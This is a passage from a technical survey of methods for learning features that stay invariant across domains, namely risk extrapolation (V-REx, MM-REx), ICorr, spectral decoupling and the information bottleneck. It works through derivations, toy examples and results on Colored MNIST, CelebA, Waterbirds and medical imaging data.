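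Deliberately raising the training loss in the easier domain makes sense here, because its low loss depends on using colour. Giving up colour lowers accuracy by 15 points there and by only 5 in the other domain, and it is the only way to bring both risks to 0.25. Krueger and colleagues plotted risk against the strength of the colour correlation for networks trained with different penalty weights, and the line became flatter as the weight grew. A moderate weight gave the lowest worst-case risk on the two training domains, so worst-case training would have stopped there, but a larger weight gave more even performance across unseen domains.

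The penalty's shape near zero determines how completely it removes reliance on colour. Consider a rule that follows colour for a random share t of the images and shape for the rest. Its average risk is 0.25 − 0.1t and the variance of its risk between domains is 0.0025t², so the V-REx objective is lowest at t = 20/λ once λ exceeds 20. Doubling λ then halves the reliance on colour but never removes it entirely, in line with the gradual decline that Wang and colleagues predict. The MM-REx penalty is 0.05t, which is proportional to t, so the value of t that minimises the objective drops from one to zero as λ passes 2.

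With two domains, the MM-REx gap equals the standard deviation of the risks. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that V-REx does not follow from risk extrapolation and that one should penalise the standard deviation instead. Their λ then limits how far the relative weights mqₑ may differ from one, in root mean square, and the objective is the worst weighted sum of the risks within that limit. They describe this as equivalent to MM-REx, but with more than two domains the λ that makes the two objectives equal depends on the predictor. For example, risks of (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have the same standard deviation, 0.47, but the gap between the worst and the average risk is 0.67 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

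### When equal risks identify the causes

Where invariant causal prediction compares whole distributions of errors, Krueger and colleagues prove that, for linear models, equal average squared errors can be enough. They make three assumptions:

1. The inputs include all the direct causes of the label y.
2. Domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the equation that produces y never changes.
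3. The noise in y is equally large for every input.

Suppose the training domains include three interventions on each input, each holding that input at a different constant. Then any linear predictor with equal risk in all the domains has the true causal weights, which are zero for every input that is not a cause.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that some weights are wrong. Among the inputs with wrong weights, at least one has no effect on any of the others, and α is the error in its weight. Holding this input at the value v doesn't change the rest of the prediction error, so the risk is α²v² plus a term proportional to v plus a constant. A quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points, so three different values of v can all give the same risk only if α is zero, which contradicts the assumption.

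If an experimenter sets a variable to only two values, equal risks may not guarantee that the predictor ignores that variable. Let y be x₁ plus noise and x₂ be y plus more noise, all with mean zero, and let the predictor be a·x₁ + b·x₂. If the experimenter holds x₂ at v, the risk is E[(y − a·x₁)²] + b²v². This risk is the same at v = 1 and v = −1 for any b. With a third value such as v = 2, the risks are all equal only if b = 0.

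Three interventions per input is a heavy requirement, since a problem with 20 inputs would need 60 domains. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, show that two domains can be enough, however many inputs there are, if the domains differ by suitable random disturbances added to the inputs. Their method, NegDRO, minimises the MM-REx objective. In the same small example, let x₁ have variance s₁, the noise in y variance s_y and the noise in x₂ variance s₂. The risk is

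R = (1 − a − b)²s₁ + (1 − b)²s_y + b²s₂.

If s₁ and s₂ both rise by the same amount from one domain to the next and s_y stays fixed, the risks are equal only when (1 − a − b)² + b² = 0, which gives the causal predictor, a = 1 and b = 0. If s₁ rises while s₂ falls by the same amount, the condition becomes (1 − a − b)² = b², which many other predictors satisfy. So the way the domains differ can matter more than the number of domains.

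Negative weights also make the objective nonconvex, and gradient descent on a nonconvex objective can stop at a poor solution. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that under their conditions every stationary point is a global optimum, so a standard gradient method works. Their proof covers linear models but not neural networks.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) applies the equal-risk idea to a single data set. It creates artificial domains by reweighting the examples according to the model's predictions. The risk is the same under all such reweightings exactly when the average squared error is the same at every predicted value. The causal predictor has this property if the noise is independent of its output. Other predictors may have it too, so Yang and colleagues need an orthogonality condition as well as equal risk to identify the causal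 one.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. When this is the only difference between domains, a representation that keeps the whole input is already invariant, so IRM does not favour another predictor over ERM's. V-REx can still penalise ERM's predictor, because its risk can differ between domains.

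A simplified version of an example from Krueger and colleagues shows the benefit and the drawback of equalising risks. Inputs come in two kinds, with the correct answers A and B, and the model has too little capacity to distinguish them. Kind B makes up 10% of one training domain and 30% of the other. ERM always answers A and has an average risk of 0.2. The only rule with equal risks chooses A or B with equal probability, and its risk is 0.5 in every domain. In a new domain where kind B makes up 90%, ERM's risk is 0.9. Equalising the risks guards against this increase, but it raises the average risk on the training domains from 0.2 to 0.5.

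Krueger and colleagues tested the idea on three versions of Colored MNIST that combine covariate shift with the usual changing relation between colour and label:

- Class imbalance varies the share p of digits from 0 to 4.
- Digit imbalance leaves out 0 and 5 and varies the share p of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7.
- Colour imbalance uses two variants of red and two of green and varies the share p of the first variant of each.

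At p = 0 the two training domains do not overlap at all in the feature that varies, and the imbalance shrinks as p approaches 0.5. With the original settings and three runs at each level, V-REx did better than IRMv1 in all three versions. To check whether IRMv1 merely had bad settings, Krueger and colleagues drew 340 random settings for each value of p and counted how often each method beat the 50% that guessing would give. These were the results at a low value of p in each version:

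| Version | p | V-REx above chance | IRMv1 above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

The zeros are strong evidence that IRMv1 fails under this much covariate shift. The evidence for V-REx is weaker, since 2.0% of 340 is about seven settings, and a practitioner would have to find them without looking at the test domain. At high values of p, the order reversed. V-REx more often produced degenerate models, which Krueger and colleagues did not count as successes. These models were more accurate in the test domain than in training, which usually means that the model has learned a rule such as "not colour".

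Krueger and colleagues also trained agents on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks. The agent received the robot's state with noise added, together with a noise-free copy of one or two of its components. They multiplied the copy by 1 and 2 in the two training domains and by 3 in the test domain. The copy predicts rewards better because it has no noise, but its relation to them changes with the multiplier. The two test tasks were making a simulated figure walk and spinning an object with a finger. V-REx outperformed IRM and ERM on both, over ten runs each. The penalty weight had been chosen on a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, so this test is fairer than the one on Colored MNIST.

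### Unequal noise

The theorem's third assumption is also the method's main weakness, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. A domain can have a high risk because the model fits it badly or because its labels are noisy, and the penalty is the same in both cases. More training can fix a bad fit but cannot remove label noise, so the model may only be able to equalise the risks by predicting worse in the cleaner domains.

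The linear experiments from the IRM paper were repeated with V-REx, with seven runs each. When the domains differed in the noise in the label's effects, V-REx recovered the true weights about as well as IRMv1, with squared errors of at most 0.008. When they differed in the noise in the label itself, V-REx failed to recover the weights. In one of these experiments, its error on the spurious weights was 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRMv1.

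The risk formula for the small linear example explains both results. If only s₂ changes between domains, equal risks require b = 0, and minimising the risk then gives a = 1, the causal predictor. If only s_y changes, equal risks require b = 1, and minimising the risk then gives a = 0, so V-REx predicts from the effect x₂ alone. V-REx gives the same wrong answer in the regression example from the earlier sections, where the label noise also changes.

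Noise also limits when the prediction of Wang, He and Cui (the physics-based analysis of penalties) holds, because the penalty can decline steadily towards zero only if the domains have equal risks once the spurious feature is gone. Suppose that domain e has risk Lₑ without the feature, and that giving the feature a small influence β lowers this risk by cₑβ. The variance of the risks then contains the term −2β · Cov(Lₑ, cₑ). If the spurious feature is more useful in the noisier domains, this term is negative for positive β, and the penalty is lower when the model uses the feature slightly than when it ignores it.

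Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for noise by subtracting an estimate of it, the variance of the label, from each risk before comparing the risks. This reduced the error of 19.2 to about 1.0, but it raised errors from below 0.01 to around 1 in the set-ups where V-REx had worked. These errors probably rose because the variance of the label includes the variation explained by its causes, and that variation can also differ between domains.

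### Penalties that allow for noise

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) subtracts from each domain's risk the lowest risk that any predictor in the class can achieve there, and minimises the largest remainder, or regret. In its setting, the solution no longer depends on the noise levels. But the best predictor for a single domain may use spurious features. In the regression example, the causal predictor x₁ has regrets of 9.1 and 19.0 because each domain's best predictor relies on x₂. Comparing regrets would therefore not favour x₁ any more than comparing risks does.

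*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) gives an upper bound on the worst risk over weighted combinations of domains, where the weights can be negative. One term of the bound isolates the noise by measuring how much the irreducible variance of the label differs between domains. The choice of predictor does not affect this term, so training can leave it out, target the other terms and match the derivatives of the risks across domains.

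Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, keep the variance penalty but apply it to a different quantity. Their method, ICorr, penalises the variance across domains of

ρₑ(f) = E[(f(x) − E[f(x)]) · y].

They call this a correlation, but it is a covariance because they do not divide by the standard deviations. Input noise that is independent of the label averages out.

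Jin and colleagues illustrate this with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST from the section on IRM. The shape bit x₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the colour bit x₂ has correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 in the two training domains. For f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the covariance is 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in one domain and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ in the other, so the two are equal only if w₂ = 0. Without noise, V-REx also finds the right predictor, but IRMv1 does not. They then add Gaussian noise to both inputs, with a different mean and variance in each domain. The covariances don't change, and ICorr has a loss of 0.18 in every domain.

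They report that V-REx collapses to the null predictor in this case, with a loss of 0.5. This cannot be the exact minimiser, because the predictor 0.71x₁ + 0.19x₂ (coefficients approximate) also has equal risk in both training domains, and its loss is only 0.173. Equal risk in two domains is one equation in two weights, so a whole curve of predictors satisfies it. V-REx still fails here, because it continues to use colour.

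Jin and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST, adding noise to the images of the second training domain only. These are the average accuracies on a clean test domain over 100 runs:

| Variance of the added noise | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | ICorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 53.7% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

ICorr loses less accuracy than IRMv1 and V-REx as the noise grows, but its average accuracy is barely above chance at the middle noise level and below chance at the highest. At the middle level, accuracy in individual runs ranged from 26.7% to 69.4%.

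Jin and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor has the same covariance with the label in every domain, but they assume that the hidden causes of the label have the same distribution everywhere. In the regression example, the variance of x₁ differs between domains, so the causal predictor's covariance with the label is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The null predictor then has the lowest risk among linear predictors with the same covariance with the label in both domains. ICorr tolerates unequal noise in the inputs, but it lacks the robustness to covariate shift that distinguished V-REx from IRM.

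## Spectral decoupling: penalising large logits

Unlike IRM and V-REx, which compare domains, spectral decoupling (SD) penalises large logits on the pooled data. The argument for this penalty starts from how cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, distributes its gradient over the training examples.

With the label y coded as +1 or −1, the margin of an example is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss on the example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope has size σ(−m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ), where σ is the sigmoid function. This size falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, a factor of about 75. If a network learns colour first, and colour alone gives an image a margin of 5, that image has almost no further effect on training, even if it also shows a shape that the network has yet to learn.

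*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analysed a simplified network on data where every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* demonstrates the effect on points in a plane forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line possible, the network used the horizontal coordinate almost alone, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but SD did. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, SD raised accuracy on adversarially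 perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7% and left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged at about 93%. The attack used the model's own gradients, which SD also alters, so a different attack might show a smaller gain.

### From weight decay to a penalty on the logits

The formal account in the same paper concerns a very wide network, whose outputs stay close to a linear function of its parameters during training. It starts with weight decay and has five steps:

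1. Write the logits on the n training examples as f = Φθ. The vector θ holds the parameters, measured from their starting values, and row i of Φ holds the derivatives of the logit on example i.
2. Multiply each row by its label and take the singular value decomposition, YΦ = USVᵀ. Each row of Vᵀ is a "feature", sⱼ is its strength, and Uᵢⱼ is the amount of feature j in example i. The network's response to the features is z = Uᵀm, where m is the vector of margins.
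3. Train with weight decay, which means minimising Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².
4. Give each example a dual variable αᵢ between 0 and 1, using the identity log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = max over α of [H(α) − αm], where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). The maximum lies at α = σ(−m), so αᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i, or its remaining pull on the parameters.
5. Solve for the parameters. For given α, the best θ is a sum of the rows of YΦ, weighted by αᵢ/λ. Substituting this back gives one condition per example:

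mᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ αⱼ, with K = US²Uᵀ.

The matrix K contains the coupling. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much examples i and j have in common, weighting each shared feature by its squared strength. A strong feature that many examples share raises all their margins together. Their αs then fall, so these examples contribute less to learning their other features.

For two weakly coupled features, *Gradient Starvation* proves, using an approximation, that making the stronger feature stronger reduces the response to the weaker one. The paper also uses a toy problem with two examples, in which U has the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) and the second feature's strength is fixed at 2. With λ = 1, solving the two conditions gives a response to the second feature of 0.21 when the first feature's strength is also 2, and 0.16 when it is 6.

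SD replaces ‖θ‖² with ‖f‖². Since ‖f‖² = ‖SVᵀθ‖², the penalty now falls on each feature in proportion to its squared strength. The best θ acquires a factor S⁻², which cancels the S² in the coupling matrix:

US²S⁻²Uᵀ = UUᵀ = I.

This leaves mᵢ = αᵢ/λ, which involves only example i. In the toy problem, every example then has the same margin m, and the response to the second feature is 0.2m, however strong the first feature is.

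### Equal margins

The last equality, UUᵀ = I, requires as many features as training examples. In other words, the network must be able to produce any set of logits on its training data. In that case αᵢ = σ(−mᵢ) turns the condition into

σ(−m) = λm.

A shorter derivation starts from a network that can set every logit separately. It minimises log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ/2)m² for each example, and setting the derivative to zero gives the same equation. As m grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution, and every training example ends with the same margin. At λ = 0.01 the margin is about 3.4, which gives the correct label a probability of 97%. At λ = 0.1 it is 1.6 (84%), and at λ = 0.001 it is 5.2 (99.5%). Loss and penalty are both sums over examples here, so dividing both by n leaves λ unchanged.

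On data that the network can fit, plain cross-entropy never reaches a minimum, because larger margins always lower the loss. For a linear model, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Images that follow the colour rule can have margins far above 1, while the exceptions barely reach it. Under SD, the exceptions end with the same margin as the other images and the same influence on the parameters.

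However, different combinations of features can produce the same equal margins on the training data. For example, a network could use colour for most images and memorise the exceptions. The result also does not explain SD's best-known success, on Colored MNIST. The SD model in that experiment classified only 70% of its training examples correctly, so it was far from giving every example the same positive margin.

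### Does the model still use colour?

*Gradient Starvation* tested the Colored MNIST models on altered images to examine what the models had learned. These images included colour without a digit, a digit without colour, and both together.

On images with only colour, ERM and SD both had an accuracy of 9.4%, about what the colour rule scores in the test domain, while IRM had 49.6%, close to guessing. ERM was more confident than SD. The average entropy of the predictions, which is zero for complete certainty, was 0.00 for ERM and 0.41 for SD. On images with both colour and digit, ERM reached 23.9% and SD 67.2%. SD's response to colour was therefore weak enough for the shape to outweigh it in most images. A coloured image without a digit is unlike anything in the training data, so these confidence levels only roughly measure how much colour matters in a normal image.

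ERM's poor result could mean that the network never learned the shapes, or that it learned them but gave them too little weight. Several studies of other data sets support the second explanation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trained ordinary ERM networks on images that paired an invariant feature with a spurious one. Even when a network misclassified every image in which the two disagreed, a logistic regression could recover the invariant feature from its representation. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, retraining just the last layer greatly improved accuracy on the exceptions. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that even the gains of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) come largely from weighting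 features better in the last layer.

These results count against the strong version of gradient starvation, in which the network fails to discover the other features. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which the features exist but the last layer hardly uses them. A penalty on the last layer's output is a plausible remedy for that. However, *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues from theory that ERM learns the invariant features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

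### Which features SD favours

Without domain labels, SD can remove a spurious feature only because of some other property of that feature, such as its scale.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which SD raises a linear model's test accuracy from below 40% under ERM to 100%. Each example has 300 inputs. One equals the label, so it is an invariant feature with no noise. Another is ten times larger and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The other 298 inputs are pure noise. The ERM model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. Because the spurious input is so large, a small weight on it yields a large margin for most examples, and the noise inputs allow the model to memorise the hundred or so exceptions.

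Equal margins explain the difference. Let w₁ be the weight on the invariant input and w₂ the weight on the spurious one. Ignoring the noise inputs, an example has margin w₁ + 10w₂ if the spurious input agrees with its label and w₁ − 10w₂ if it doesn't. These margins are equal only if w₂ = 0. Puli and colleagues prove that the noise inputs cannot offset a nonzero w₂ as long as there are fewer inputs than examples, so a linear model with equal margins on all the training data uses only the invariant input. That model also gives each example the margin that minimises its contribution to the SD objective, so it is the exact minimiser for every λ above zero. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties only shrank the spurious weight gradually.

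The result requires a feature that determines the label without error, and fewer input dimensions than training examples. Puli and colleagues argue that many perception tasks have such a feature, since hair colour in a photograph determines the label "blond". Colored MNIST does not, because its labels are randomly flipped. Puli and colleagues also acknowledge that when a model has more parameters than examples, many different predictors have equal margins, and something else, such as weight decay, has to select among them. This leaves a gap in the theory, since a network that can fit any labels is guaranteed to reach equal margins under SD, but the proof that equal margins remove the spurious feature applies only to a model without that capacity.

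Puli and colleagues also dispute gradient starvation as the explanation. The gradient starvation theorem assumes that each feature belongs mainly to one example, so different examples have little in common. In their data, however, two examples with the same label and the same spurious input have an inner product of 101 before noise. The cancellation is also incomplete, because a linear model with 300 inputs cannot supply 1,000 features. SD still works on this data, as do three other losses they designed to discourage large margins. This supports their view that equal margins are what matters.

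In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show that, for linear models, SD is equivalent to logistic regression with ordinary weight decay on whitened data, meaning data transformed so that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. On the original data, weight decay penalises ‖w‖², which favours inputs with a large variance because a small weight on such an input can change the logit a lot. SD removes that advantage by penalising the average squared logit, which equals wᵀΣw when the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ.

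So SD helps when a spurious feature is influential because of its scale. A result from the same paper shows that it does not select for features that are stable across domains. Holstege and colleagues consider an invariant feature, a spurious feature and more noise inputs than examples, and derive the max-margin classifier on the whitened data in the limit of many examples. All its training margins are equal, so SD gives the same classifier up to a constant factor. The weights on the two features are those of least squares. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, and both features carry noise of variance 0.01. After correcting for scale, the weights are 0.97 on the invariant feature and 0.02 on the spurious one. If the noise in the invariant feature has variance 1 instead, the weights become 0.27 and 0.58, and the classifier relies mostly on the spurious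 feature. Least squares failed in the same way in the regression example from the section on IRM.

Holstege and colleagues whitened the representations of trained networks and refit only the last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 points. It did not change significantly on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and the spurious feature is a negation word. The whitened classifier did rely more on low-variance features there, but negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and some examples may require them. Holstege and colleagues list as a limitation that whitening assumes the spurious features are the simple, high-variance ones.

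### Hair colour in CelebA

The main test on photographs in *Gradient Starvation* used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond from dark hair. Hair colour is correlated with gender, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data (1,387 of about 162,000 pictures). The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy in the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender:

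| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| SD | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

SD came within five points of group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. However, the experiment used the penalty (λ/2)(f(x) − γ)², with separate values of λ and γ for each class, instead of the penalty in the derivation. The values were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for dark hair, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond hair. They were tuned for the best accuracy in the worst group, so group labels still influenced the result.

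The variant also treats the two classes differently. Repeating the equal-margin calculation with these numbers gives a margin of about 4 for blond hair and 1.6 for dark hair. The rarer class, which contains the worst group, gets the larger margin. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting the class imbalance, which is one reason the paper gives for using separate penalties.

Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison with more careful tuning of ERM, including its learning rate and weight decay. They chose settings in two ways, by worst-group accuracy on validation data or by average accuracy across classes, which requires no group labels. Their SD also had separate settings for each class. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over two runs, on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic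 group:

| Data set | ERM, tuned with group labels | SD, tuned with group labels | ERM, tuned without | SD, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

SD improved on ERM by 7 to 13 points in every comparison, with or without group labels. But the 43-point gain on CelebA shrank to about 9 points once ERM had the same kind of tuning. The best ERM model on CelebA used a large learning rate and strong weight decay, and its training was stopped at epoch 13. Its losses were about the same on examples that followed the spurious correlation as on those that did not. Puli and colleagues conclude that such settings partly imitate SD by keeping the margins from growing.

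The size of λ differs widely between studies. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) used 10 for both classes on CelebA, over 100 times the values above, and 0.001 on two other data sets. Puli and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the penalty, so their λ must be half as large to have the same effect.

### Medical images

These methods are meant for unseen domains such as new hospitals. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue slides from a hospital in Helsinki. They compared SD with weight decay on four test sets, each more different from the training data than the last. SD was more accurate by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 points, with the largest gain on slides from a Dutch hospital. Pohjonen and colleagues used the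 simple penalty and chose λ = 0.01 on validation data from Helsinki, so the comparison did not depend on tuning to the new hospital.

Much of SD's gain on the Dutch slides seems to come from tolerance to differences in staining. Adjusting the colours of those slides to match the Helsinki slides raised the accuracy of the weight-decay networks by 7.5 points, though SD still did better. SD also raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points when the researchers blurred the images, but made no difference when they weakened haematoxylin, the stain that highlights cell nuclei.

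To test a spurious feature directly, Pohjonen and colleagues cut small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, all the cancerous images had the squares and none of the benign ones did. Accuracy was 75.2% with weight decay and 83.7% with the variant of SD with four hyperparameters, compared with 87.5% for networks trained on images that all had squares. The simple SD penalty brought no improvement. The variant's hyperparameters were tuned extensively on the test set itself, and small changes to them considerably reduced the accuracy. Some setting of SD can therefore counter the squares, but someone without test data would have had little chance of finding it.

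The last experiment tested detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with a separate collection as the test set. In one training set, the positive and negative cases came from similar sources. The other added over 100,000 negative X-rays from a single centre in Valencia, so a network could do well in training by recognising where an image came from. This lowered the area under the ROC curve, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, by almost the same amount for both methods (0.065 and 0.067). Pohjonen and colleagues say that SD had the higher scores on both training sets, but the figures in their text are higher for weight decay (0.812 against 0.778, and 0.747 against 0.711), so it is unclear which method did better. They conclude that SD did not prevent the networks from learning the source of the images. They advise removing obvious spurious correlations from the training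 data first, which requires knowing what those correlations are.

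## The information bottleneck: penalising the variance of the representation

Spectral decoupling penalises the network's final output, whereas the information bottleneck usually penalises the representation one layer earlier. It is based on the idea that a model should keep only as much of its input as it needs to predict the label. If an animal's shape already determines the label, the background adds no information about the label, so the penalty encourages the model to discard the background.

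*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek. With X for the input, Y for the label and Z = Φ(X) for the representation, the objective is to minimise

−I(Z; Y) + λ · I(Z; X).

Here, I denotes mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. Entropy, written H, measures that uncertainty; a fair coin flip, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit. In practice, the ordinary training loss replaces the first term. If the representation Z is discrete and computed from the input X without randomness, the second term is the entropy H(Z), because knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Z. Compressing the input then means lowering the entropy of the representation.

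### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to domain generalisation to fix a failure of IRM. They classify problems by how much the invariant features reveal about the label Y. The features are fully informative if Y is independent of the input X given those features, and partially informative otherwise.

In the standard Colored MNIST, shape is only partially informative about the label. Colour depends on the label after the random flips, so it carries information about the flips that shape lacks. Without the flips, shape would be fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues argue that in most data sets labelled by people, the object is fully informative about the label, because annotators look at the object and ignore its surroundings. A blurred picture is an exception, since an annotator may guess the animal from the background.

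When the features are partially informative, a classifier that uses the spurious feature has different optimal weights in different domains, and IRM can detect this difference. When they are fully informative, many classifiers can classify every training domain perfectly, and the IRM constraint does not distinguish between them.

### Where compression helps and where it misleads

A two-bit example shows the problem. Let x₁ be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the label equal x₁. The spurious bit x₂ equals x₁ in a fraction p of examples, where p varies between domains but always exceeds one half. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

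When w₁ > |w₂|, the output has the same sign as x₁, so the classifier makes no training errors. If the risk is the error rate, a classifier without errors is optimal in every domain. All these classifiers therefore satisfy the IRM constraint, and even infinitely many training domains would exclude none of them. Their predictions differ only when x₂ falls outside its training range. With weights of 1 and 0.5, an example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3 gives an output of −0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong. Only a classifier with w₂ = 0 is correct for every value of x₂.

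At p = 0.9, a representation that keeps both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, and one that keeps either bit alone has an entropy of 1 bit. The spurious bit alone gives an error of 10%, so the invariant bit alone is the lowest-entropy representation that allows perfect classification, and finding it requires no domain labels.

The next example reverses the roles and makes the invariance constraint necessary. Let the label be the exclusive or (XOR) of two fair bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and flip it with probability 0.25. The spurious bit copies the label after this flip, with an error rate of 0.1 in one training domain and 0.2 in the other. The two invariant bits have an entropy of 2 bits and allow an error of 25% at best. The spurious bit has an entropy of 1 bit and a lower error in both domains, so the bottleneck favours it. A representation that computes the XOR would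 also have an entropy of only 1 bit, but its error would still be 25%. The invariance constraint rules out the spurious bit because that bit's relation to the label differs between domains.

Both kinds of spurious feature can occur in the same problem. Ahuja and colleagues describe an example that has a noisy copy of the invariant bit and a noisy copy of the label. The invariance constraint excludes the copy of the label but permits the copy of the invariant bit, which the entropy penalty then excludes. This is the reason for combining the two penalties in IB-IRM.

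### From entropy to variance

The ideal IB-IRM problem is to minimise the average entropy of the predictor's output over the training domains, while keeping the average risk below a threshold and the classifier optimal in every domain. Ahuja and colleagues turn this into something trainable in four steps:

1. Replace the constraints with weighted terms, using the IRMv1 penalty for invariance.
2. Replace the entropy within each domain with the entropy over the pooled data. The pooled entropy is at least as large as the average within domains, because knowing the domain cannot raise the uncertainty on average.
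3. Bound the entropy from above. Among all continuous variables with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so h(Z) ≤ ½ log(2πe · Var(Z)).
4. Penalise the variance itself, which rises and falls with this bound.

The result, in averaged form, is

(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ_IRM · (1/m) Σₑ (IRMv1 penalty in domain e) + λ_IB · Var(Φ(x)).

Setting λ_IRM to zero gives IB-ERM. The original formula sums over domains, with the variance inside the sum, so dividing by m changes neither weight.

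Using variance instead of entropy also avoids a technical problem. The entropy of a continuous variable falls towards minus infinity as the variable shrinks to a point, so the theory requires adding a little noise to the output. Variance doesn't need this noise because it cannot fall below zero.

However, a low variance does not guarantee a low entropy. In the two-bit example with p = 0.9, the weights (1, −0.8) give an output variance of 0.36, compared with 1 for the weights (1, 0), but the output takes four values instead of two, so its entropy is higher. Both classifiers are perfect in training, so a penalty on variance alone would favour the one that uses the spurious bit.

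The training loss corrects this, provided that it depends on the margins, as cross-entropy does. Examples on which the bits agree have the margin w₁ + w₂, and the others have w₁ − w₂. The output variance is

p(w₁ + w₂)² + (1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)²,

so the objective separates into the same trade-off between loss and squared margin for each group. Both groups end with the same margin, as under spectral decoupling, which requires w₂ = 0 for every λ_IB above zero. In this example, then, the success of the variance penalty depends on its interaction with the loss as well as on compression.

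The penalty's position in the network also matters. The theory applies it to the output of a linear model, but on coloured digits Ahuja and colleagues found it much more effective on the layer just before the logits. At that layer, a network can reduce the penalty without compressing anything, by shrinking the features and enlarging the last layer's weights to compensate. Weight decay on the last layer limits this rescaling, which IRMv1 prevents by fixing the classifier.

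### When a guarantee is possible

The same paper's theorems concern the ideal, entropy-based problem. They assume a classification model in which a linear rule on the invariant features determines the label, and random noise then flips it with probability q < ½ in every domain. The observed inputs are an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features. The lowest achievable worst-case error is q.

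The first theorem concerns the support of the invariant features, which is the set of values they can take. If a new domain can add values to that support, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of q. The theorem assumes that the invariant features are bounded in training and that a gap separates the two classes. With at least two invariant features, the boundary can be tilted slightly within the gap, so infinitely many boundaries fit the training data equally well. A new domain can consist entirely of points that the chosen boundary classifies differently from the true one, and the error there is 1 − q.

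Linear regression does not have this problem, because its training data can determine every coefficient exactly and the same coefficients apply outside the training range. In classification, the labels only indicate which side of the boundary each point is on.

Suppose the invariant features take no new values. ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious features in a new domain also occurs in training, even when their classifiers use spurious features. Both can fail if the spurious features can take new values. Because there is a gap between the classes, a classifier can put a small enough weight on a spurious feature without changing any training prediction, but a large enough value of that feature in a new domain will change the prediction there.

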